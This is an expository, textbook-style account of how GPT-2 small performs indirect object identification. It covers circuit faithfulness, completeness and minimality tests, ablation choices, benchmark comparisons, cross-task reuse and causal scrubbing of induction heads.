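The three-step IOI algorithm produces no answer when both names occur twice, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary was tired. John gave a drink to". If GPT-2 small followed the algorithm literally, the model's logit difference on such prompts would average about zero.

When Wang and colleagues tested such prompts, they also ran a control, in which the inserted sentence repeated the subject's name instead.

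| Inserted sentence | Logit difference | Probability of IO | S scores above IO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Repeats S | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Repeats IO | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control shows that an extra sentence doesn't hurt performance by itself. Repeating "Mary" removes about two thirds of the logit difference, so the model relies on detecting repeated names. But the algorithm can't explain why the model still usually chooses "Mary". Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as to S2, but they didn't work out the implications.

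### The circuit on prompts that repeat both names

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran both the full model and the published circuit on prompts that mention the indirect object more than once before the blank. They generated 200 DoubleIO prompts, which mention it twice, and 200 TripleIO prompts, which mention it three times.

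| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 90% |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 129% |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 259% |

The model's average logit difference is 2.118 on DoubleIO but 1.23 on Wang and colleagues' prompts, although both sets repeat the indirect object once. The inserted wording differs, so a student should quote the exact text along with the score. Nainani and colleagues also say that the model predicts the right name over the wrong one about 89% of the time on DoubleIO. That figure is the average logit difference converted to a probability, and it may differ from the share of prompts the model gets right.

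A circuit is supposed to behave like the model even when the model does badly, so the circuit's high scores here are a flaw. Nainani and colleagues traced the gap between circuit and model to the way a circuit is run on its own. Researchers replace the activations outside the circuit with averages, and the published circuit includes the duplicate token and induction heads only at S2. On a DoubleIO prompt, those heads would also detect the repeated "Mary" at her second mention (IO2), but the averaging removes their output there. The rest of the circuit therefore receives a signal that "John" is repeated but none for "Mary".

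Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking. In effect, the experimenter gives the circuit the answer by deciding which repeated name counts as S2. For example, head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between S2 and IO2 in the full model, but in the isolated circuit it attends to S2 more than twice as much as to IO2. Ordinary IOI prompts can't expose the problem because they contain only one repeated name.

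The attention of the other S-inhibition heads suggests why the full model usually succeeds. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to S2 even when "Mary" is repeated, and 8.10 also favours S2. The name movers therefore receive a signal against both names, but a stronger one against "John". Why these heads favour S2 is unknown. They may do so because it is the more recent repeat or because it is the subject of the last clause, but we can't tell which from the DoubleIO prompts, where S2 is both.

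### The same heads with more connections

Nainani and colleagues repeated the path patching search to find out how the full model handles these prompts. They found the same name movers, S-inhibition heads and early heads. At IO2, the early heads help to suppress the right answer, which is the opposite of their effect at S2.

Adding the missing paths from IO2 made the circuit worse at the task, which brought it closer to the model. The DoubleIO circuit needs 10 edges beyond the original 110, and its score of 1.621 is 77% of the model's. The TripleIO circuit needs 20 extra edges, and its score of 0.974 is 79% of the model's.

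Nainani and colleagues describe this as complete reuse of the circuit's 26 nodes, which is accurate only if a head counts as one node wherever it acts. Wang and colleagues defined a node as a head at a particular position, so the early heads at IO2 are new nodes by their definition. The set of heads and their functions still carry over, which is a substantial result.

Name order also affects the model's score on DoubleIO, which is 2.829 when the indirect object comes first and 1.199 when the subject does. Nainani and colleagues suspect that the previous token head 2.2 determines which repeated name the model suppresses. At the token after a name, this head places about 0.57 of its attention on that name if the name came first in the sentence, and about 0.27 if it came second.

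This explanation has two problems. First, a stronger record of Mary's first mention should help the model detect that her name is repeated and give it a lower score, yet the model does better when her name comes first. Second, the first name is always followed by "and", so head 2.2 may be responding to that word instead of to the order of the names. Replacing "and" with "alongside" would test this.

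### What an average over templates hides

The researchers who found the circuit had no good explanation for why the logit difference varied across their original 15 templates, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. They suspected that each template uses a slightly different circuit. If so, the circuit they found may be only the one most active across the whole set.

A student can start by measuring how much of the spread comes from the templates. With equal numbers of prompts in each of $T$ groups, one for every combination of template and name order,

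$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{LD}) = \operatorname{Var}(\mu_t) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sigma_t^2,$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation within group $t$. The total variance is about 2. If the group means had a standard deviation of 1, template and order would account for half of it, and the names, places and objects for the rest.

Averages can also make a circuit look more faithful than it is. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports, for each prompt, the isolated circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the model's. The percentages are consistently higher for BABA prompts, where the subject comes first, than for ABBA prompts. Percentages for the middle half of the prompts can span as much as 50 points, and a few outliers reach tens of thousands of per cent.

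Those outliers come from dividing by a model score close to zero, which makes the order of averaging important:

| | Model | Circuit | Circuit as a share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 80% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1,000% |
| Average the scores, then divide | 2.05 | 2.1 | 102% |
| Divide, then average | | | 540% |

In this made-up example, the circuit looks nearly perfect at 102%, although it matches the model on neither prompt. It is safer to report the average absolute difference between the circuit's score and the model's for each template and name order, along with the worst group. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) goes further and treats ABBA and BABA as separate datasets, because the important parts of the sentence come in a different order in each.

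### Circuits traced one prompt at a time

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt to test how circuits vary. The researchers used 100 prompts for every combination of the 15 templates and two name orders, and kept those the model answered correctly. For each head that attends strongly to some token, their method splits the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components. It removes the most influential outputs until the head's attention to that token falls below a threshold, then repeats the process for the components that produced them.

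GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two clean groups by name order, ABBA and BABA, with no clear grouping by template. The discoverers' suspicion was partly right, but name order matters much more than wording in this model. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by wording instead.

Head 9.9 appears in both of GPT-2 small's groups but receives different signals in each. In the typical BABA circuit, several heads mark the indirect object as the second item of a pair, and head 8.6 writes a matching signal at END that makes 9.9 attend to the indirect object. In the typical ABBA circuit, the signals have vaguer labels related to parallel structure. A language model wrote these labels, and Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive.

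They conclude that the two name orders use distinct mechanisms. But the signals reaching head 9.9's query in the two typical circuits point in roughly opposite directions, as one would also expect from a single signal with two settings, "first of the pair" and "second of the pair". Wang and colleagues' experiments with the S-inhibition heads favour this simpler reading, because the name movers could still use a position signal taken from the other name order.

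*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* sets out tests for whether two circuits are specialised. If they are, each should do badly on the other's inputs, removing the edges unique to one should harm performance only on that circuit's inputs, and swapping their internal representations should cause errors. The paper found circuits that differed in structure but failed these tests.

Some of the difference between circuits found with different templates is noise. On IOI in GPT-2 small, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that components' importance varies from input to input, even when computed exactly. A comparison between templates therefore needs a baseline, such as the difference between circuits found on two random halves of the prompts from one template.

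### From names to colours

A circuit might also carry over to a different task. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) gave models a worked example, then listed three coloured objects and asked for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 small did poorly, so they used the 24-layer GPT-2 medium. It always named one of the three colours, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

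They first found the IOI circuit in the larger model, then compared it with the circuit for colours. Of the 32 heads that ranked in the top 2% for either task, 25 were shared. In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word and late mover heads copy an answer. The difference lies in between:

| | IOI | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated word | The subject's name | The object in the question |
| Heads that steer the movers | Inhibition heads | Content gatherer heads |
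| Their signal | Which name to avoid | Which object to look for |
| Heads found only in this circuit | Three inhibition heads and negative mover 19.1 | Three content gatherer heads |

Only 3 of the 18 components in the model's circuit for choosing a later year also belonged to its IOI circuit, so not every pair of tasks overlaps as much as the colour task and IOI do.

The inhibition heads were also active on the colour task, but they spread their attention over all the colours and gave no useful signal. Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and head 19.1 to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours.

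| Heads changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover 19.1 | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The change caused no new mistakes. But it isn't a practical way to improve the model, because the experimenters had to know which colours were wrong. Head 19.1 directly lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so its part of the gain is unsurprising. The inhibition heads provide better evidence. With all four heads changed, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the IOI circuit. This suggests that inhibition heads also influence mover heads when the words aren't names.

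### A class test with held-out templates

A class can test how far its own account of IOI carries over in five steps.

1. **Divide the templates.** Use ten of the 15 for exploration and set five aside. Write two more test templates, one that repeats the indirect object in an inserted sentence and one that mentions it after S2, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John saw Mary and gave a drink to". The second helps to show whether the S-inhibition heads favour the most recent repeat or the subject of the clause. Make 100 prompts for each template and name order, with the same names throughout.

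2. **Explore and fix the method.** Find the important heads using only the ten exploration templates, then settle the ablation method, the score and the cut-off for calling a head important. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, repeat the search on random subsets of the data and keep only the components that come up consistently. A class can do a simple version with 20 subsets.

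3. **Write down predictions.** Each one needs a number or a direction, and a result that would count against it:

| Test prompts | Example prediction | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Five held-out templates | 9.9 has the largest direct contribution in all ten groups | Another head leads in two or more groups |
| Repeated IO | The isolated circuit scores higher than the model | The circuit scores the same or lower |
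| IO mentioned after S2 | 7.3 and 7.9 still attend mostly to S2 | They attend more to the later "Mary" |

4. **Run the test prompts once.** Report all 14 groups separately, including those where the model itself does badly. With a standard deviation of 1.4 and 100 prompts per group, two groups' average logit differences can differ by about 0.4 through chance alone. Among so many comparisons, a few will probably exceed that.

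5. **Record every change of plan.** Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, fixed the decision rules for an automated study of IOI in advance and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome. The study logged every later change with its date and whether anyone had already seen the affected result. Across thousands of reasonable combinations of settings, two analyses led to different short descriptions of the circuit 73.2% of the time. Using the same prompt variant lowered this only to 72.3%, while using the same score lowered it to 59.4%. If a class changes its score along with its templates, it can easily mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

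## Testing whether the circuit is complete

When Wang and colleagues ablated all attention-head activity outside the 26-head circuit, the average logit difference on ordinary IOI prompts fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. But ablating the three name movers also barely lowers the full model's score, because backup heads take over. A circuit could therefore leave out important heads and still score well, so they added two more criteria.

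### Three criteria

$M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the circuit, and $F$ is the average logit difference. $C\setminus K$ is the circuit with a further set of heads $K$ ablated, and $M\setminus K$ is the model with only $K$ ablated.

**Faithfulness** means that the circuit scores about the same as the model, so this gap is small:

$$|F(M)-F(C)|.$$

**Completeness** means that the two scores stay close when the same heads are missing from both. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, this gap should be small:

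$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|.$$

**Minimality** means that every head $v$ in the circuit matters in at least one situation. There must be some set $K$, not including $v$, for which this change is large:

$$|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|.$$

To see why faithfulness isn't enough, suppose a model contains two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, that run in parallel. The model scores 3 if at least one of them works and 0 if neither does.

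| Ablated | Model | $C_1$ alone | $C_1$ and $C_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| All of $C_1$ | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An analyst who found only $C_1$ would have a perfectly faithful circuit. The second row shows that this circuit is incomplete, because the model still works when $C_1$ is removed but the circuit doesn't.

The example also shows why the minimality test needs the set $K$. Ablating one head of $C_1$ changes nothing while $C_2$ is intact, so every head looks unnecessary. If $C_2$ is ablated first, ablating any head in $C_1$ lowers the score from 3 to 0.

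The main text of the IOI paper misprints the minimality formula as the difference between $F(C\setminus\{v\})$ and $F(C\setminus K)$. With that version, a head that contributes nothing would pass the test as long as ablating $K$ reduced performance enough. The caption of the paper's minimality plot has the right formula.

### How the circuit did

The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried ten random sets, each class of heads in turn, and sets built by a greedy search that adds one head at a time to maximize the completeness gap. For comparison, they ran the same tests on a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backup and negative name movers and the three less distinct early heads.

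| Heads ablated | Gap for the 26-head circuit | Gap for the 13-head circuit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.1 |
| Random sets and whole classes | Small | Large, with the model scoring much higher |
| Sets from the greedy search | Up to 3.09 | Similarly large |

The simpler circuit is at least as faithful as the full one, so the reason to include the other 13 heads comes from the second row, not from faithfulness. Without the name movers, for example, the model can fall back on its backup heads, but the simpler circuit has none.

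The greedy search found gaps of up to 87% of the original logit difference, which is unrelated to the 87% faithfulness result. Wang and colleagues list four sets that mix heads from several classes, such as 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2, but couldn't identify what the circuit was missing. All four sets include at least one induction head and one previous token head, so a student could start by looking for other ways the model detects the repeated name.

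The circuit fails the test because completeness requires a small gap between circuit and model for every set of heads. Searching for the worst case is a harsh test, though, and a large gap on one unusual set may matter little in practice. Students who repeat the search should check their code against the definition, because the paper's pseudocode chooses the head that most changes the circuit's own score rather than the one that most widens the gap.

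All 26 heads pass the minimality test, some only just:

| Head tested | Already ablated | Circuit's score before and after | Change, as a share of 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10, 3.0 | 1.90, 0.60 | 37% |
| 9.6 | 9.9, 10.0 | 1.91, 2.11 | 6% |
| 7.3 | The other S-inhibition heads | 0.43, 0.24 | 5% |
| 9.0 | All name movers and negative heads | 0.45, 0.41 | 1% |

Because the formula takes an absolute value, a head can pass whether it helps or hurts. For example, ablating the name mover 9.6 raises the score in this setting. The choice of $K$ also matters. When testing the induction heads 5.8 and 5.9, Wang and colleagues first ablated the two negative name movers.

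One baseline value in the reported results is inconsistent with the rest. The row for head 9.9 lists the intact circuit's score as 2.62, but the faithfulness result implies 3.10. A student should measure this baseline directly.

### The MLPs

All these scores come from runs in which every MLP and layer norm works normally. The 87% therefore measures the 26 heads together with these other parts, whose roles Wang and colleagues did not explain.

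Ablating MLP 0 alone reverses the sign of the logit difference. Ablating any one of the later MLPs has little effect, but ablating all eleven together brings the logit difference to −1.1, which makes the wrong name about three times as likely as the right one.

The later MLPs may share some work so widely that ablating one has little effect. Or ablating all eleven may disturb the residual stream so much that the heads stop working, even if no MLP does anything specific to IOI. Ablating the MLPs in progressively larger groups, and checking the heads' attention patterns each time, would help distinguish these explanations. The completeness test can't distinguish them because its sets contain only heads.

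### The reviewers' objections

During peer review, one reviewer objected to comparing average scores. If $f_M$ and $f_C$ are the model's and circuit's logit differences on a single prompt, then

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[f_M-f_C]\bigr| \le \mathbb{E}\bigl[|f_M-f_C|\bigr].$$

Faithfulness as defined above is the left side, in which errors in opposite directions cancel.

The conference's program chairs also considered some claims overstated or poorly supported, and asked for a more critical discussion of limitations. In the published paper, Wang and colleagues kept the average as their score. They say the circuit fails the most challenging tests, and they list the components they don't understand.

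A researcher who helped them answer the reviewers later defended using averages, arguing that an explanation of why a model does well needn't cover the random variation in its individual predictions. Otherwise, even an untrained network, which does nothing interesting, would need a detailed explanation. The researcher conceded that explaining a model's successes isn't enough for someone who wants to understand its failures.

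### How the score depends on the test

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* warned in 2024 that a faithfulness score depends heavily on the ablation method. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, give recent figures for the IOI circuit. They use a normalised score,

$$f = \frac{F(C)-F(\varnothing)}{F(M)-F(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ is the model with everything outside an empty circuit ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit's average matches the model's, and a score above 1 means that the circuit does better at the task than the model does.

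The tests covered the 26-head circuit and three circuits found by automated methods. ACDC removes edges one at a time, EAP-IG ranks them using gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which ones to keep. The tests used mean, resample, and optimal ablation. Optimal ablation replaces outputs with constants trained to keep the model's predictions as close to normal as possible.

| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
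|---|---|---|---|
| 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

The Edge Pruning circuit is the furthest from the model under mean ablation but the closest under resample ablation, where the 26-head circuit is the furthest.

A student who keeps the 26 heads active at every token position is testing a much larger circuit than the published one, which restricts each head to a single position. This restriction also let the published circuit outscore the model on prompts that repeat the indirect object.

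The result also depends on whether the circuit is made of **nodes or edges**. Including a head as a node includes all its connections, even those the task doesn't use. A circuit made of edges can leave those out, so it can be much smaller for the same score.

### IOI as a benchmark task

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, fixes these choices in advance. Its IOI task has 40,000 prompts, each with predefined corrupted versions, and a private test set with names and objects that don't appear in the public data. The four models tested include GPT-2 small.

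Instead of judging one circuit, the benchmark judges a method for finding circuits. The method ranks all the edges, and the benchmark builds circuits from the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on up to 100%. If $f(C_k)$ is the normalised score with a proportion $k$ of the edges, the distance from the model is

$$\mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

A lower score is better. A companion score, the area under $f$ itself, is higher for circuits that do the task well, even if they do it better than the model.

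Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit, which let them check the ranking directly by calculating how often an edge from the true circuit ranks above one from outside it. In the table, lower is better in the first two columns and higher is better in the last.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
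| Patching each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Gradient estimate for each edge | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| Averaged gradients for each edge | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Gradient estimate for each node | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

Patching each edge gave the best result on GPT-2 small but ranked the known circuit's edges worse than a random ranking did. Mueller and colleagues suspect the ranking was poor because the method is slow and they ran it on too few examples. The method also tests edges one at a time, so it can miss edges that matter only in combination. A method's good score on GPT-2 small doesn't guarantee that it can find the right edges elsewhere.

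The distance also gives little information about small circuits, because it is an integral over the proportion of edges, and circuits with up to 10% of the edges cover only a tenth of that range. Plotting $f$ at each size is more useful for finding a circuit small enough to explain in class.

A second part of the benchmark starts from Wang and colleagues' explanation and tests how well methods can find where the heads in the published circuit store two signals, the position and the identity of the repeated name. The score is the average squared error in predicting the logits after swapping a signal. Distributed alignment search, the trained method behind the "illusion" dispute, had errors of 1.93 for position and 2.19 for identity. Swapping each head's whole output gave errors of 2.26 and 2.67, so isolating the signals helped only modestly.

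### Whether the circuit makes the model's mistakes

GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on only 884 of Zhang and colleagues' 100,000 IOI prompts. A program that always output the right name would agree with the model on the other 99.1%, so an average over all the prompts gives almost no information about the model's mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues therefore measured agreement separately on all 884 prompts the model got wrong and on 10,000 of those it got right.

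| Circuit | Correct answers, mean | Mistakes, mean | Correct answers, resample | Mistakes, resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

With mean ablation, the 26-head circuit gives the right name on about 85% of the prompts where the full model gives the wrong one. With resample ablation, the circuit reproduces more of the model's mistakes, but it is also wrong on many more of the prompts the model gets right.

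Every IOI circuit agreed with the model less often on the model's mistakes than on its correct answers, even when Zhang and colleagues compared mistakes only with correct answers that were equally close. They controlled for closeness because mistakes tend to be close calls, where a small difference between circuit and model can flip the answer. The rarity of mistakes doesn't fully explain the gap either. In a separate experiment, they gave mistakes half the total weight while ACDC was choosing edges. Agreement on mistakes rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

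An automated search for what the 26-head circuit was missing chose 63 extra combinations of head and position. On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that GPT-2 Small got wrong, the larger circuit reproduced 75.1% of the mistakes, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.34% to 98.93%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41% of the mistakes. Shifting the logits towards the repeated name, by an amount that lost about as many correct answers, reproduced 20%.

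Much of the improvement came from information about the object. When the IOI paper appeared, one of its authors suggested that a word like "bone" might bring in other components, since a dog is a plausible recipient. Zhang and colleagues tested the object's effect by making the added heads read "snack" in its place, while the rest of the computation still used the original sentence. This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced mistakes. When they held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. So the object affects the answer partly through heads that were already in the circuit, although the experiment doesn't show which property of the object matters.

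Five heads in layer 0 had a smaller effect by changing how the indirect object's name is represented. Passing only this change to the name movers' keys reproduced 35 of the 137 mistakes. The published circuit does not include these heads at the indirect object's position.

The larger circuit has more than three times as many nodes as the original but still fails to reproduce a quarter of the model's mistakes. A circuit can't explain a mistake if it gives the right name where the model gives the wrong one. Even reproducing a mistake doesn't prove that the circuit has the right mechanism, since it can reach the same wrong name in a different way.

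### Smaller sets and other seeds

He and colleagues searched for the smallest set of heads that can carry the answer. They took pairs of prompts that differ only in which name repeats, ran the model on one prompt, and replaced some heads' outputs at END with the same heads' outputs from the other prompt. The replacement succeeded if the model then preferred the other prompt's answer. They tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts.

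In GPT-2 small, three S-inhibition heads (7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) together succeeded 90.5% of the time. The best pair succeeded 46.6% of the time and the best single head 7.2%.

The rest of the model runs normally, and the three heads' outputs come from a run in which earlier heads have already detected the repeated name, so the result doesn't show that these three heads can do the task without the other 23. It does support Wang and colleagues' account of the S-inhibition heads as the step that steers the name movers' attention away from the repeated name.

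He and colleagues repeated the search in five models with the same architecture. These shared a training recipe and differed only in their random seed. In each one, exactly one pair of heads succeeded more than 90% of the time:

| Model | Smallest set | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 90.5% |
| Seed 21 | 8.4, 10.10 | 96.3% |
| Seed 49 | 8.0, 10.7 | 90.7% |
| Seed 81 | 8.7, 10.5 | 97.5% |
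| Seed 343 | 8.6, 10.0 | 90.5% |
| Seed 777 | 8.7, 9.0 | 95.6% |

Head numbers within a layer are arbitrary, so 8.6 in one model has no special relation to 8.6 in another, but layers are easier to compare. All five pairs combine a head in layer 8 with one in layer 9 or 10, while GPT-2 small's set has no heads after layer 8. The answer may therefore take a different path through these models, but He and colleagues didn't work out what each head does.

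The counts also depend on the cut-off. At 95%, three of the five models still need two heads, the other two need three, and GPT-2 small needs four. In one of the five, the count at this cut-off rose from two to three and fell back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed above 97%. GPT-2 small was also trained on different data, so its larger set may be unrelated to the seed.

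### A similar core in different models

Models with different heads might still represent the answer in similar ways. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looked for a shared representation in six models, from GPT-2 small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

The method looks for directions in the residual stream that both vary between prompts and affect the choice of name. Let $H$ hold the activations, with one row per prompt and the average subtracted, and let $J$ hold the gradients of the output with respect to those activations. The singular value decomposition

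$$HJ^\top = U\Sigma V^\top$$

ranks patterns of variation by how strongly they do both. Mapping the first $r$ columns of $U$ back into the stream, as $H^\top U_r$, gives a subspace that Schiffman calls a core.

A core at END alone was enough to preserve the answer, and flipping it reversed the answer, but removing it had little effect. Schiffman therefore extracted one core at S2 and another at END, which together had 16 to 143 dimensions, depending on the model. The results below are for new names and sentence frames. A score of 1 means the model reliably favours the right name, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means it reliably favours the wrong one.

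| Change to the cores | Range across six models |
|---|---|
| Keep only the cores at both positions | Above 0.99 |
| Flip the core at either position | Below 0.07 |
| Remove both cores | 0.53 to 0.69 |

Removing both cores gave values from 0.52 to 0.71 on Wang and colleagues' prompts, so in some of the models, part of the information remains outside the cores.

Schiffman also fitted a linear map that predicts the core at END from the core at S2. When Schiffman replaced the S2 core with the one from the paired prompt, each model's own map predicted an average of 77% of the resulting change at END. A map from a different model predicted 60% after the two models' activations were aligned, and none when the alignment was shuffled.

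The prompts in each pair differ only at S2, and the models answer at END, so any model that does the task must move information from S2 to END. The new evidence is that a small, roughly linear part of the stream, the core, carries most of this information, and that the relation between the two positions is similar across model families. This is compatible with He and colleagues' results, because different sets of heads can move the same information. Finding the core can't replace finding a circuit, because the core doesn't identify the components that write or read it.

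### What a partial circuit is good for

Wang and colleagues defend detailed study of a single task by comparing it to research on model organisms in biology, where findings about one species often apply to others. Their circuit was incomplete, but by studying it they found backup heads, negative name movers, and heads that pass on a word's position instead of the word itself. Other researchers could then look for these elsewhere.

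Researchers can also make useful predictions from an incomplete circuit. Knowing that GPT-2 small relies on repeated names, a member of Wang's team took about an hour to think of prompts that repeat the indirect object, which the model gets wrong far more often. The team concedes that someone could have found such simple prompts without the circuit. The colour task in GPT-2 medium provides stronger evidence. Merullo and colleagues used what they knew of the inhibition heads to choose an intervention that nearly doubled the model's accuracy on that task.

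How much of the circuit a student needs depends on what they want to explain or predict. The 13-head version is enough to explain how the model usually predicts "Mary" when "John" appears twice. To predict what happens when the name movers are missing, the student also needs the backup heads. Predicting which sentences the model will get wrong requires information about the object that neither version of the circuit includes.

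## Causal scrubbing tests of both explanations

Replacing every activation outside a circuit with its average tests whether the circuit contains the right components, but barely tests claims about what each one computes. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed a stricter test in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). The analyst writes down the explanation precisely, then replaces every activation that could change without hurting performance if the explanation were right. If performance drops, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

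### One resampling step

A hypothesis has three parts. The first is a graph $G$ that computes exactly what the model computes, split into whatever pieces the analyst wants to discuss. The second is a smaller graph $I$, the interpretation, whose nodes stand for simple facts such as "the previous token is A". The third is a mapping from each node of $I$ to a node of $G$. Under the hypothesis, any node of $G$ that no node of $I$ maps to is irrelevant.

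The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. For each relevant input to a node, it picks another text on which the interpretation gives the same value, and takes the activation from that text. For each irrelevant input, it picks a random text. It repeats this for the nodes further back, so one run can mix activations from dozens of texts.

Take the sequence A B C A, where an induction head should predict B. According to the textbook explanation, the head's query depends only on the current token, its key only on the previous token, and its value only on the current token. Each of these can therefore come from a different text:

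| Part of the induction head | What has to match | A permitted replacement text |
|---|---|---|
| Query at position 3 | Current token is A | B D C **A** |
| Key at position 1 | Previous token is A | **A** D B C |
| Value at position 1 | Current token is B | D **B** A C |

In the second row, position 1 of the replacement text holds D instead of B, but A comes before that position in both texts. If the explanation is right, the last A still attends to position 1 and the head still copies B. If the trained head's key also depends on the current token, D may attract less attention than B did, which would make the prediction worse.

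The usual score is the percentage of performance recovered,

$$R = \frac{L_0 - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_0 - L_{\text{model}}}\times 100\%,$$

where $L_{\text{model}}$ is the ordinary model's loss and sets the 100% mark. $L_0$ sets the 0% mark. Chan and colleagues usually obtained it by shuffling which correct answer goes with which output, but they used a different baseline for induction. The score can be negative or exceed 100%, so it isn't a true fraction.

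### The induction experiment

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* studies a model with two attention-only layers of eight heads each. The model adds position information to queries and keys but not to values. The researchers used the heads' attention patterns to identify 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads and 0.0 as the previous token head.

The test used 300-token passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and scored only the predictions that follow certain tokens. A token qualified if, on average, a simple induction rule predicted the next token better than a table of common word pairs did. The selection didn't depend on whether induction helped in each particular case, so the test also covers what makes the model use induction in some cases and not others.

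The ordinary model's loss on these predictions was 0.160. Replacing the induction heads' outputs with their outputs on an unrelated passage raised it to 0.213. The scores below are percentages of this 0.053 gap, with a loss of 0.213 scored as 0% and a loss of 0.160 as 100%.

The procedure was simpler than the general algorithm. The relevant parts kept their values from the real passage, and everything else came from one other passage, the same one throughout for a given example. The researchers tested the query, key and value separately, then all three together:

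| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Add the average effect of other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Add a window of three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leave four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Simplify three of those heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5. Describe the previous token head's exceptions | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

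The first refinement accounts for the many first-layer heads that attend partly to the current token, whatever the passage. This changes the token's representation predictably, and the induction heads have probably learned to use the changed version. For the key, the refinement also includes other heads that attend to the previous token on average.

The second lets the query and key use the last three tokens. An induction head may respond more strongly to X A B ... X A, where two tokens match, than to A B ... A.

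The third deals with heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which often attend to every copy of the current token. At the word "Democratic", for example, head 0.2 also attends to all the earlier occurrences of the word. All the copies have the same embedding, so the head's output is about the same as if it attended only to the current one. But an attention pattern from another passage puts attention on the wrong positions and ruins this output. Leaving these three heads and the previous token head alone raised the score to 91%, but made the explanation less informative about what they do.

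The fourth refinement therefore splits the output of each of the three heads into what it would be if the head attended only to the current token, and a remainder. Only the remainder comes from the other passage. The score falls to 86%, but the hypothesis is now specific about these heads.

The last refinement covers places where head 0.0 doesn't behave like a previous token head. In "I've", for instance, "ve" attends past the apostrophe to "I". The researchers wrote a rule that marks a position as atypical if it follows "a", "an" or part of certain quotation marks, or if the current token is a full stop or "to". They then took the head's attention from another passage with the same label at that position. This is the only step that swaps values between different inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. (The post's last paragraph gives the improvement for the key as 94% to 97%, but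 by its own figures it was 91% to 94%.)

The copying half of the textbook account did well from the start, scoring 90% for the value input. The matching half did worse because these heads use much more than the current token to decide where to attend. Using path patching, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also found evidence that a window of recent tokens and other first-layer heads play a part in the matching.

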